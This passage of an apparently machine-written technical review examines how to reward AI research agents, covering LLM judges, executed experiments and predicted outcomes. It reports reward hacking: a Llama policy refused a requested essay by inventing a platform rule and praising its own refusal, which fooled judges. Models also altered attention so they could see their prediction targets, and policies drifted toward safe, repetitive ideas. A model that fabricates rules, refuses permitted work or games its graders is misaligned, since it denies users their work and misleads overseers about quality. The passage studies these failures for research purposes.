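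*√ min(log M, K)*

Once *M* is the limiting factor, moving the policy further brings no more real gain and risks overoptimisation. More data raises the ceiling only slowly. If the formula holds, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, raises it by about 40%. The formula fitted the data well, but a plain logarithm of *M* did almost as well in several tests. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

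Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. By 2026, a policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to actively manipulate a judge.

### Reasoning judges as rewards

A language model judge can give a score immediately or reason in writing first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared the two kinds as sources of reward for training models to answer general user requests. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scored examples to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Non-reasoning judges learned to predict only the score. Reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and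 then reinforcement learning rewarded them for giving scores close to the gold judge's.

These judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B). Training used GRPO with eight answers per request and ran for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge graded each policy's progress on 1,000 held-out requests.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

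Liu and colleagues found out why by reading the outputs. When a user requested an essay of at least 350 words on habits for success, the Llama policy refused to write it. It claimed that platform rules forbade essays, added a marker suggesting that the response was over, and praised its own refusal. It then made up a rule that banned exactly what the user had requested. It used this strategy consistently across the 100 examples the team inspected.

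The trick worked on the gold judge, even after the team rewrote the judge's instructions to describe it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the popular benchmark Arena-Hard. On creative writing, the small Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies did not do as well on the benchmark, so the strength of the effect depends on the starting model. Still, the result shows that a second language model is not a safe check on a policy trained with the first, because the same trick may work on both. Research judges need other checks, such as real experiments or human experts.

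The judges' accuracy did little to predict these results. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. A version that had not learned from the gold judge's written reasoning scored 85.1, and the gold scores of policies trained on it fell. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with rubrics written by the gold judge scored 89.7, but policies trained on it also ended up reward hacking.

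In a smaller experiment, the judges compared pairs of answers. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.99 by the conversion above. The two judges would be almost equally good at choosing the best of 16 candidates, with their picks averaging 1.68 and 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. In training, however, the policy's gold score collapsed with the non-reasoning judge and climbed with the reasoning judge.

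### What a training judge needs besides average accuracy

*R-Align* (2026) found the same mismatch with two judges that performed similarly on three standard benchmarks. A policy trained with one kept improving, while a policy trained with the other got markedly worse at general tasks, science and code. For training, a judge also has to rank the attempts within each group correctly, stay accurate as the policy changes, resist persuasion and take little compute to run.

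Ranking matters because GRPO rewards only relative quality, as *GRRM* (2026) points out, so a judge's errors can give a good attempt a negative advantage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows how to calculate this risk when the errors are random. For example, a proposal in a group of eight might have a true quality one standard deviation above the group's average. A judge whose correlation with quality within the group is 0.9 would give this proposal a negative advantage about 1% of the time, compared with 27% for a judge whose correlation is 0.5. Most proposals are closer to the average, where mistakes are more common.

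The judge's scores also need to differ within each group, even when they only supplement a test of the result, as in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026). *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a judge's scores barely vary across the policy's outputs, so a less accurate judge whose scores vary more can train the policy better. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that finer rating scales often improved training without consistently making the judge more accurate.

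Developers have to measure all this on the current policy's outputs, because training keeps changing them, and a judge that did well on last month's proposals can do badly on today's. When Lin and colleagues never updated their predictor's records, its rankings eventually became worse than random. Retraining the judge on fresh labels helps. If a developer does this in *k* equal stages, the reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues rises by *βd* ln *k*, assuming that *α* and *β* stay the same and that the distances from each stage add up to *d*.

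Research proposals and papers are written partly to persuade, which makes them hard for a language model judge to score accurately. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording often raised judges' scores for flawed solutions, and that all the judges it tested were vulnerable. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to oversell its results before it learned to improve them. AI agents that do alignment research have already gamed their scores.

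Meeting the other requirements takes more computation. Liu and colleagues set aside as many processors for the reasoning judge as for training the policy. Comparing answers in pairs took about six times as long as scoring them one at a time, because a group of eight answers contains 28 pairs. Shortening the reasoning saved computation but made the judge worse. Their 8-billion-parameter judge with the longest reasoning wrote an average of 982 tokens before each score, and the one with the shortest wrote 43. Policies trained with the shortest-reasoning judge reached high rewards sooner and showed more reward hacking.

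## Can running the experiment serve as the judge?

If a proposal makes a model worse, the measured score falls no matter how persuasively the proposal is written. Execution rewards therefore avoid one of the main weaknesses of language model judges, which is that persuasive writing can sway them. But execution rewards cost far more, and when Si and colleagues trained a policy on them, it learned to favor safe proposals.

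### From an idea to a reward

The policy, Qwen3-30B, worked on two problems. In the pretraining problem, it had to improve nanoGPT, a small open-source program that trains language models from scratch. One round went as follows:

1. The policy read the existing code and wrote 128 ideas in ordinary language.
2. For each idea, a builder model wrote ten versions of the code change. If a version did not fit into the existing program, the builder saw the error log and had up to two chances to revise it. The system kept the first version that fitted.
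3. A scheduler found free GPUs and started the run, which trained a model of 124 million parameters for 25 minutes on eight GPUs.
4. The system measured the validation loss. The reward was 1 divided by the loss, or zero if the run failed.
5. GRPO compared the 128 rewards and updated the policy. The builder stayed the same.

The post-training problem started from a program that uses GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The reward was the highest accuracy the model reached on a fixed set of questions within a fixed training time.

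| | Pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per round | 128 | 256 |
| GPUs running in parallel | 1,024 | 256 |
| Reward for the original program | 0.307 | 0.480 |
| Average reward, first round | 0.194 | 0.253 |
| Average reward, end of training | 0.246 (68 rounds) | 0.343 (40 rounds) |
| Best reward in each round | No clear rise | No clear rise |

The reward depends on the builder as well as the idea. In a separate test, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training ideas ran successfully when the same model built them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 built them. A good idea earns zero if the builder cannot get it to run, which is less than a useless idea earns if it runs.

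Models can also hack measured rewards. During early development, they repeatedly changed the small model's attention mechanism so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues responded by fixing the evaluation settings and making the small model predict one token at a time. In the post-training problem, they kept the scoring code in a file that the builder could not change.

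### Why the average rose but the best did not

A laboratory looking for a discovery needs one idea that clearly beats the existing method, and a higher average is of little use without one. On both problems, the average reward at the end of training was still below the original program's, because failed runs counted as zero.

Much of the improvement may have come from avoiding failures. If every pretraining idea that ran merely matched the original program, raising the share of working ideas from 63% to 80% would raise the average reward from 0.194 to 0.246.

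The reward formula encourages this. The best pretraining recipe that the team found by other means lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.141, which raises the reward by only 0.011. A crash lowers the reward by 0.307, about 27 times as much. Even an idea that good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to have a higher expected reward than leaving the program alone.

The policy's behaviour fits this explanation. In the first pretraining round, 51 of the 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, and by the last round 119 were. One change replaced one standard method of normalising the network's signals with another, and the other averaged the model's weights over the course of training. The policy also reasoned for less and less time before proposing an idea. Ideas that followed long reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated.

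The set-up may also have made repetition easier, because each problem had only one prompt. A policy that found a safe answer was never given a task where that answer failed.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training problem. Showing the policy earlier ideas and their results brought no significant improvement. A bonus for longer output kept the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward no longer rose. A penalty for resembling the previous round's ideas preserved variety, but the reward rose no faster than before. The team stopped all three runs early, so longer training might have given different results.

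### Searching with the same reward

Evolutionary search did find better ideas in the same two environments. In pretraining, the best recipe cut the time to reach a fixed loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the human record was 2.1 minutes. In post-training, the best accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% that the best student scored in a Stanford course with the same problem. A lead that small could be luck, since the search took the highest score from about 500 ideas.

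The pretraining search needed about 800 ideas, compared with roughly 8,700 for reinforcement learning. But this is not a fair test of the two methods, because stronger models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) wrote the ideas for the search. Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while the other two levelled off early.

In the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026), one of the project's two lead researchers, presents the work as a form of search and argues that such a search can cover more ways of training models than researchers could explore by hand.

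Search and training can also be combined. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model on one problem at a time and let it build on its best earlier solutions. They also replaced the average reward with an objective that favours exceptional results:

*objective = log(average of e^(βR))*

Here *R* is the reward and *β* controls how much the highest rewards count. Training favours ideas with the highest average reward when *β* is close to zero, and ideas with the highest possible reward when *β* is very large.

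Suppose a safe idea always earns 0.5, while a risky one earns 0.7 a tenth of the time and 0 the rest of the time. The risky idea averages only 0.07, so ordinary training would soon steer away from it. The new objective favors the risky idea once *β* exceeds about 11.5.

The team tested this on GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. On an H100 chip, their best kernel for one competition took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry and 5,390 for the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model. The improvement over the untrained model can't all be attributed to the new objective, because the independent attempts did not build on earlier solutions.

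*CURIO* (2026) points out that a high *β* may reduce exploration of promising directions that score badly at first. The method also produces a policy for a single problem, and that policy doesn't need to be good at anything else.

### What the runs cost

Execution rewards become very expensive for larger models. Training for 100 updates, with 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals per situation, would require 25,600 experiments. Lin and colleagues estimated that these would take 1.15 million GPU-hours, at 45 GPU-hours each. At their price of $14.208 per GPU-hour, the experiments would cost about $16.4 million, so they predicted most results instead of measuring them.

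The nanoGPT experiments were much smaller. Eight GPUs running for 25 minutes use 3.3 GPU-hours, so all 68 rounds needed at most about 29,000 GPU-hours. At the same price per hour, 25,600 experiments of this size would cost about $1.2 million. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also scored 25,600 attempts per problem, but their experiments were so quick that the main expense was running and training the model, which cost about $500.

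### Training agents on machine-learning engineering

Machine-learning engineering falls between these extremes. Its usual test is a set of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. An experiment typically takes minutes, and the competition supplies the metric.

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) reports that a trained model with 3 billion parameters beat much larger untrained ones on 8 of 12 competitions. The comparison used the best of the trained model's 128 final attempts.

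*AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 134 competitions and tested it on 22 others. The model's work would have won a medal 27% of the time before training and 52% of the time afterwards, close to GPT-5.2's 56%. With plain GRPO and the same number of updates, the figure was only 35%.

The improved method saves every program the policy writes, including broken ones, as a starting point for later training. It picks among these starting points by multiplying the spread of each one's recent rewards by its room left for improvement. This avoids running experiments on tasks where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, which would teach the policy almost nothing.

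These results are more encouraging than those of Si and colleagues, partly because the policy improved on competitions it had not trained on. Training on many tasks may have helped, since no single safe idea would work for all of them. But a medal rate reflects reliable, competent work more than discovery, and some of the gain came from an increase in valid submissions from 85% to 100%.

Smaller datasets reduce the computation needed for training. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 60 Kaggle competitions into 848 artificial tasks, most with fewer than 200 examples each. This cut the average experiment from 196 seconds to 14, so 25,600 experiments would take about 100 hours of computation instead of 1,400.

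Their reward also weighted improvement more heavily than 1/loss does. A policy could earn 0.4 for correct formatting and a valid submission, and up to 0.6 more for passing increasingly difficult performance thresholds.

Another way to save computation is to charge the policy for it. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, subtracted a price for each second that an experiment took:

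*adjusted reward = measured reward − price per second × running time*

The penalty for each second used was based on an estimate of the reward per second that the best earlier attempts had earned. Within the same time budget, the policy trained with this penalty scored 19% better on average than one trained without it, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest gains.

Penalizing running time created a new opportunity for reward hacking, because a program that crashed on its first line would incur almost no penalty and could score higher than an honest attempt. Tian and Yang therefore penalized every failed program as if it had run for the full time limit, and added a further penalty of 10 points. Penalizing running time also discourages slow experiments, some of which may be the most valuable.

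### Do results from small runs hold at larger scale?

There is fairly good evidence that training on small experiments can give a policy skills that are useful in larger ones, even if the particular recipes it finds are not. The 30-billion-parameter model of Zhou and colleagues won medals in 3 of 22 real competitions before training on the tiny artificial tasks and in 6 afterwards. The gain depended on the software that organised the agent's work. With a second system the number rose from 4 to 6, and with a third it stayed at 3.

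Lin and colleagues found that skill can also carry over between model families. They trained a policy without any experiments on the Qwen3 family, then ran its proposals for Qwen3 models. The average gain was about two and a half times that from GPT-6-sol's proposals, even when GPT-6-sol could consult records of experiments on other families. The test did not cover much larger models.

There is less evidence about the recipes. Si and colleagues did not test their best ideas on larger models or other datasets, and they warn that the gains may not carry over. Kernel speedups can carry over unpredictably even when only the hardware changes. For one competition, Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed kernels only on H100 chips during training, yet their best kernel was more than twice as fast as the best human entry on the older A100. For another, they trained on Nvidia's H200 and tested on AMD's MI300X,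 where their kernels were no faster than the best human one.

A small run is an imperfect judge of a large one, so the selection formula from the previous section applies. If gains at the two scales have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 ideas in small runs will average 1.62 standard deviations above the mean at large scale, compared with 3.24 with perfect correlation. A harder search may also favour ideas that exploit peculiarities of small models.

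Laboratories can catch many of these false successes by repeating the highest-scoring experiments at a larger scale. Repeating the top 1% of 25,600 ideas at 45 GPU-hours each would cost about $164,000. Laboratories could then use the results to correct the rewards.

### What a measured result leaves out

A measured gain doesn't show that the metric was worth improving. The organisers of the kernel competition praised the winning design of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, but warned that it stored intermediate results at low precision, which could make calculations numerically unstable in full workloads. The rules allowed the low precision, and the reward counted only speed once a kernel had passed the correctness checks.

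A gain also doesn't show that the policy's explanation is right. In the search by Si and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a small bonus for correct answers with more reasoning steps. The run reached 65.6%, far above the original 48.0%, but the same code also changed the learning rate and switched to a simpler training objective that the search had already found to work well. Tuning the settings with that simpler objective and no bonus reached 69.4%. Someone would have to run the same code without the bonus to find out whether it helped, and the policy gets no reward for proposing that comparison.

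Some good ideas will score badly because their benefits appear only in larger models or long after a 25-minute run would have ended. Repeating the best small experiments at a larger size will miss these ideas, because they scored too low to be repeated. The benefits of other research appear only in later work. A better way of measuring model behaviour, for example, might improve hundreds of future experiments without lowering the loss in the run that introduced it.

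## Can a model predict an experiment's result well enough to train on?

A language model can predict an experiment's result for less than a dollar. In two October 2026 papers from Amazon and university researchers, Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of such predictions, and Lin and colleagues used them as rewards to train a policy. The policy improved, but the predictor needed regular correction with real experiments.

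### Predictions without past records

Language models have only recently become useful predictors. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reported that leading models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than chance at picking the better of two research ideas.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja et al., 2026) found more skill in newer models, though on a different task. Three models proposed and ran 288 changes to solutions for eight Kaggle competitions. Five models then predicted each new score from the task, the current code and the proposed change. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for 49% of the variation in results (a correlation of 0.7) and got the direction of the score change right 82% of the time.

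Half of these changes were meant to make the score worse. This widened the range of results and probably made the task easier than ranking proposals that all aim to improve a model. Accuracy also varied widely between competitions. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variation in a competition on toxic comments but 39% in one on dog breeds.

All five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a move of about 1.2. This is a minor problem for training, because shrinking every prediction by the same factor doesn't change their ranking. The models also showed no sign of overrating their own ideas, which would have been a problem for a laboratory that used one model as both policy and judge.

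### What past experiments add

Wang and colleagues tested whether records of real experiments improve the predictions of their research world model. Each prediction is for one environment, which consists of a starting recipe, the data, a computing budget and an evaluation. Because repeating an experiment can give different results, the model predicts the median gain over the starting recipe.

The team collected 2,653 records from nine environments. Six involved pretraining small language models, two involved post-training, and one involved making a model run faster. The experiments took 171,862 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about half a million dollars at the team's assumed price of $3 an hour.

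They measured accuracy by Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted ranking with the real one. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They used Claude Opus 5 as the predictor and put the records in its prompt, without changing its weights.

| Environment | Records supplied | Correlation without records | Correlation with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining OLMo3-100M | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
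| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a model mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Speeding up a model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.506 | 0.774 |

If predictions and results follow bell curves, the rise in the average is equivalent to ranking 79% of random pairs correctly instead of 68%.

Records from other environments helped less. The team gave the predictor 244 records from four pretraining environments and asked it about 71 changes in a fifth. Across five such tests, the average correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729. It rose in every test, but in two the confidence interval for the gain included zero.

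Records from other environments can mislead, as happened with one proposed change in the NanoChat environment. The change was a variant of Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that turns measured errors into weight updates). Similar changes had mostly helped in the other environments, so a simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But NanoChat's starting recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the result 0.036 worse. Even without records, Opus 5 predicted that the result would be 0.035 worse.

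The lookup method had the same trouble across all five tests. Its average correlation was 0.36, below the 0.63 that Opus 5 achieved with no records. Using results from another environment evidently takes some understanding of how the recipes differ.

Where relevant records exist, though, they matter more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 models on OLMo3-100M and found correlations from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest without. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest setting raised the correlation to 0.89.

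*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when models forecast the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Adding related runs to the prompt cut the error on loss curves by 39%, while letting the models search the literature and run code helped little. Reasoning made more difference for Bansal and colleagues, whose predictors had no records. More reasoning effort raised the share of variation that Opus 5.5 explained from 35% to 49%.

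### Choosing which experiments to run

The most direct use of these predictions is to decide which experiments to run. Wang and colleagues had the predictor choose three proposals from each group of 16, then measured regret, the difference between the best gain in the group and the best among the three chosen. Using records from the same environment cut regret by an average of 58%, and using records from other environments cut it by 52%.

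These percentages make the benefit of records look larger than it is. In the tests with records from elsewhere, average regret was 0.0111 bits per byte for random choices, 0.0025 for predictions without records and 0.0012 with them. Most of the improvement over random choice therefore came from what the model already knew. The records reduced regret by a further 0.0013, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006 between repeated runs of an unchanged recipe.

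The benefit was clearer over several rounds. In simulated research projects with 24 experiments each, starting with records from the same environment raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and starting with records from other environments raised it by 11.6%. Using predictions to score 16 proposals cost about $6.30, compared with $127 for a typical experiment.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested how much selection could improve a research agent that wrote 15 candidate programs at each step and ran one. They had found language models unreliable at forecasting exact results, so they used a judge that compared candidates in pairs to choose which to run. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, the agent scored 0.684 with random choices and 0.711 with the judge. Letting the judge run small pilot experiments first raised the score to 0.729.

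Running every candidate and keeping the best at each step would have given 0.748. The judge with pilot experiments thus achieved about 70% of the improvement available from this kind of selection, but even perfect choices would have left the agent well short of the published results. To improve further, the agent would have needed better candidates, which training on a judge is supposed to provide.

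### Turning predictions into rewards

Lin and colleagues call their training method LM2LM. The policy was Qwen3.8-27B, the predictor was GPT-6-sol, and a third model was the builder. The predictor started with 100 records of real experiments in its prompt. Over 96 updates, the policy wrote about 24,600 proposals, with each group of eight addressing the same research situation.

Using the predicted gain directly as the reward would have let tasks with large gains dominate training. The team therefore divided each prediction by a scale *τ* for its task and limited the result:

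*reward = clip(predicted gain / τ, −6, 6) + diversity bonus*

The scale *τ* is the larger of the variation between repeated runs of the starting recipe and the typical spread of recent predictions for that task. The limits of −6 and 6 prevent one extreme prediction from having too much influence on an update.

The diversity bonus favours kinds of change that are rare within the group. Suppose three of a group's four valid proposals change the learning rate and the fourth changes the normalisation. The normalisation proposal gains about 0.52 standard deviations of the group's predicted rewards, and the other three each lose about 0.17. An unusual idea can therefore beat a common one whose predicted gain is slightly higher.

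A proposal that repeats an earlier one scores one point less than the worst valid proposal in its group. A proposal that the builder cannot implement scores −6. These rules discourage the kind of repetition that Si and colleagues saw.

Real results of earlier attempts were scarce, so the team filled many of the histories in the policy's prompts with predicted results. A wrong prediction could therefore mislead the policy twice, first as a reward and later as a supposed result in a prompt.

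### Keeping the predictor accurate

Lin and colleagues split the quantity they wanted to increase into two parts:

*average real gain = average predicted gain + average prediction bias*

The bias is the real gain minus the predicted gain, with gains measured on the reward scale. All three are averaged over the policy's current proposals, so the average bias changes as the proposals change. Training raises the average predicted gain without any information about the bias. If the average predicted gain rises from 1 to 3 while the average bias falls from 0 to −2, the average real gain stays at 1 and the proposals have not improved.

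The team therefore paused after updates 16, 40 and 64 to run 31, 38 and 31, respectively, of the policy's highest-rated untested proposals. The proposals were spread across the training tasks, and the team added their results to the predictor's prompt. With the 100 initial records, this made 200 real experiments, or about one for every 120 proposals scored.

### Results against GPT-6-sol

The team then ran real experiments on ten tasks kept out of training. These tasks used the same model families as the training tasks but different model sizes or training budgets. Seven involved autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, and three involved diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens. The table shows the average gain per proposal.

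| Source of proposals | Autoregressive (thousandths of a bit per byte) | Diffusion (hundredths of a nat per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records in its prompt | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 records in its prompt | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained with LM2LM | 17.1 | 7.1 |

The autoregressive average makes the trained policy look more dominant than it was. The Qwen3 family supplied only 12 of the 60 research situations but about four-fifths of the total gain. Without Qwen3, the policy averaged 4.4, compared with 3.1 for the best alternative. Across all 60 situations, it beat GPT-6-sol with records only 52% of the time, and it lost every such comparison on NanoChat. The diffusion results were more consistent, and there the trained policy beat GPT-6-sol with records 72% of the time.

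The large gains on Qwen3 did not depend on training with Qwen3 records. The policy from the previous section that trained without them averaged 53.7 on the Qwen3 family, compared with 67.6 for the main version.

GPT-6-sol was also the judge, so the policy learned to write better proposals on average than the model that scored them. This fits the idea that models judge research better than they produce it. Records seem to have been more useful to the judge than to the policy as examples to copy. When the team trained Qwen3.8-27B to imitate the 114 past proposals that had worked, its average on autoregressive tasks fell to −23.0.

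The experiments and predictions for LM2LM cost about $40,100, a third less than the $60,000 needed to collect 300 records for a prompt. The predictions cost less than $900, so nearly all the money spent on rewards went on the 200 real experiments and other real runs. Reinforcement learning brought the total to $56,100. Running every proposal would have cost millions.

### When the records stayed fixed

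In their central comparison, Lin and colleagues trained a second policy whose predictor kept its original 100 records. They extended both training runs to 128 updates and gave the main version a fourth round of corrections. At each stage, they ran the policies' proposals on the held-out autoregressive tasks and checked how often the predictor ranked pairs correctly.

With fixed records, the predictor's pairwise accuracy fell from 72% at update 16 to 37% at update 128, below the 50% expected from guessing. The corrected predictor's accuracy was still 61% at update 128. Among the proposals that the fixed predictor's rewards would have reinforced, the share that were actually below their group's average rose from 18% to 55%.

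The two policies had learned to propose different things, so the team also scored one set of proposals with both sets of records. On the main policy's proposals at update 128, the predictor ranked 44% of pairs correctly with the original records and 61% with the updated ones, so the new records caused the improvement.

An accuracy of 61% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.34, so this predictor would be a weak judge for picking experiments. It was good enough for training because the team kept correcting the errors that the policy was learning to exploit. Testing the fixed predictor at update 16 would not have revealed that it would later fail.

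Training with fixed records still had some value. A version that kept the same 200 records throughout averaged 14.8 on the autoregressive tasks after 96 updates, compared with 17.1 for the corrected version. The gap was much larger on NanoChat, where the policy trained with 100 fixed records averaged −10.8, compared with −1.9 for the corrected one.

### Why test the top-rated proposals?

Overestimates do the most damage among the proposals a predictor rates highest, because those are the ones training reinforces. Picking the highest predictions also tends to pick out overestimates. Testing the predictor on these proposals is therefore more useful than testing it on random ones, even though a random sample would give an unbiased picture of its errors. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes a related point about language model training in general, concluding that overoptimisation comes mainly from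 a judge's errors among high-reward answers.

The NanoChat change from the first section, which altered how much text the model processed between weight updates, shows the difference. The first round of tests on top-rated proposals included seven with this change, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor then gave the change a low score, and its share of NanoChat training proposals fell from a peak of 45% to 8% by update 64.

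In a version that tested random proposals, none of those tested in the first round had this change. If the 40 training tasks supplied equal numbers of proposals, about 4% of the proposals had the change, and a random sample of 31 would miss it about 30% of the time. The correction came only after the second round, and the change's share reached 80% before it fell.

Random testing can also introduce new errors. In one random test, a change to how OLMo-3 models combine information from different parts of a text happened to produce a good result. The predictor began to rate the change more highly, and the change eventually appeared in 53% of the policy's proposals on held-out OLMo-3 tasks, although it made the models worse on average. A lucky result does less harm when the predictor already rates the proposal highly, because the rating has less room to rise.

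The policy averaged 17.1 on autoregressive tasks with top-rated tests and 10.8 with random ones. OLMo-3 accounts for the whole difference, so the size of the difference may depend largely on that one lucky result. Random testing did worse than starting with 200 records and never updating them.

Testing only top-rated proposals means that good ideas the predictor underrates never get tested, and the policy learns to stop proposing them. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different rule in a search for better machine-learning programs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 497,000 logged programs to predict what a program would print, including errors and scores. Their system ran a selected program if the prediction was uncertain or the predicted score would set a new record. One version also gave programs with uncertain predictions a bonus when choosing between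 candidates. They did not train the agent that wrote the programs, so it remains unclear whether LM2LM would benefit from these rules.

### Another way to correct the rewards

In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) tested predicted rewards on Kaggle-style competitions. Their predictor was a copy of the policy's starting model with no further training, so the policy had no stronger judge to learn from. They ran real experiments for about 10% of the groups throughout training. Scores are average leaderboard percentiles on competitions kept out of training.

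| Source of rewards | 4B policy: GPU-hours | 4B policy: score | 9B policy: GPU-hours | 9B policy: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 | – | 9.6 |
| Real experiments only | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| Corrected predictions, 10% real | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

At both sizes, training on predictions alone gave about 70% of the improvement from training on real experiments and used less than a third of the computing time. Mixing in the real results without correction still did not match training on real experiments.

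The successful version used two corrections. One fitted a curve that converted predicted scores into estimates of the real ones, and updated the curve as new results arrived. The other gave the real results more weight when the converted predictions were less accurate. Yang and colleagues prove that uncorrected bias can leave a gap in performance that further training doesn't remove, and that under certain conditions their corrections shrink the gap.

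The curve can only rise or stay level, so it cannot move a proposal above one with a higher predicted score. Two proposals with the same predicted score also get the same corrected score, even if the predictor consistently overrates one of them. The curve could not have singled out the bad NanoChat change, whereas a record describing it can. However, Lin and colleagues have to fit their growing collection of records into a prompt.

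Surprisingly, the corrected version scored higher than training on real experiments alone. This might be because predictions are less noisy than single runs, but the differences of one to three points might also be partly chance.

### What this means for the missing judge

LM2LM is the most direct evidence so far that a better judge can teach a model research judgement. The policy learned which changes suit which models, and some of what it learned also applied to a model family it had not trained on. The judge did not have to be very accurate, and it used far fewer resources than running every experiment.

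But the judge depended on records of past experiments, which are another possible bottleneck. A laboratory training on such a judge would need an archive of results and would have to keep adding to it.

Those additions could become expensive for larger models. One OpenRSI task needs 18,432 H100-hours per run, so 200 runs would take about 3.7 million H100-hours and cost about $11 million at $3 an hour. Smaller runs would be cheaper, but their results might not hold at larger scale.

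Stopping bad runs early could save some of this money. In pilot tests by Zhao and colleagues, using GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to help choose which run in a set to continue took at least a third less training than keeping the current leaders. However, no forecasting method they tested reliably identified runs that would eventually fail.

LM2LM also covered a narrow part of research. Lin and colleagues tested single proposals, not whole projects in which each result shapes the next question. The held-out models had 115 million to 486 million parameters, far fewer than leading models. The policy could combine known kinds of change, choose their settings and suggest variants, but the data, model size and evaluation stayed fixed.

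The goal of the experiments was always to make a small model better at predicting text. Wang and colleagues showed that a model can also predict the results of some post-training and inference experiments, but they did not train a policy on those predictions. As with execution rewards, someone always had to choose the metric first.

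## Can a judge score ideas and plans that nobody has tested?

A judge that grades ideas directly needs neither a metric nor an experiment, so it could cover the open-ended questions that measured and predicted rewards leave out. To teach a judge what a good idea looks like, developers have used the contents of published papers, the citations those papers received, and the journals that accepted them. Two teams then trained a policy with such a judge. Both report higher-rated plans or ideas, but neither has tested them by experiment.

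### Grading plans against a hidden rubric

Goel and colleagues at Meta used the language model Llama-4-Maverick to write research goals based on published papers. For each paper, it wrote up to three goals, each with 15 rubric items and a reference solution summarising what the original researchers did. Claude 4 Sonnet then cut each rubric to ten items and kept the best goal for each paper. The machine-learning training set has 6,872 goals, each from a different paper accepted at NeurIPS or ICLR, two leading AI conferences.

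The policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, receives only the goal. The grader is a copy of the same model with fixed weights, and it receives the plan, the rubric and the reference solution.

A model can usefully grade itself this way because the rubric makes grading easier than planning. For the goal about improving tool instructions, described in the first section, one rubric item requires the method to explore a wide range of ways of using the tools, which the goal doesn't mention. The grader only has to check whether the plan covers this point. Without the rubric, it would have to detect the omission itself, and it has no more knowledge than the policy that wrote the plan. The rubric's extra knowledge comes from the paper, and training passes some of it on to the policy.

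The grader also checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and using money and effort efficiently. A rubric item counts as satisfied only if that part of the plan breaks none of the guidelines.

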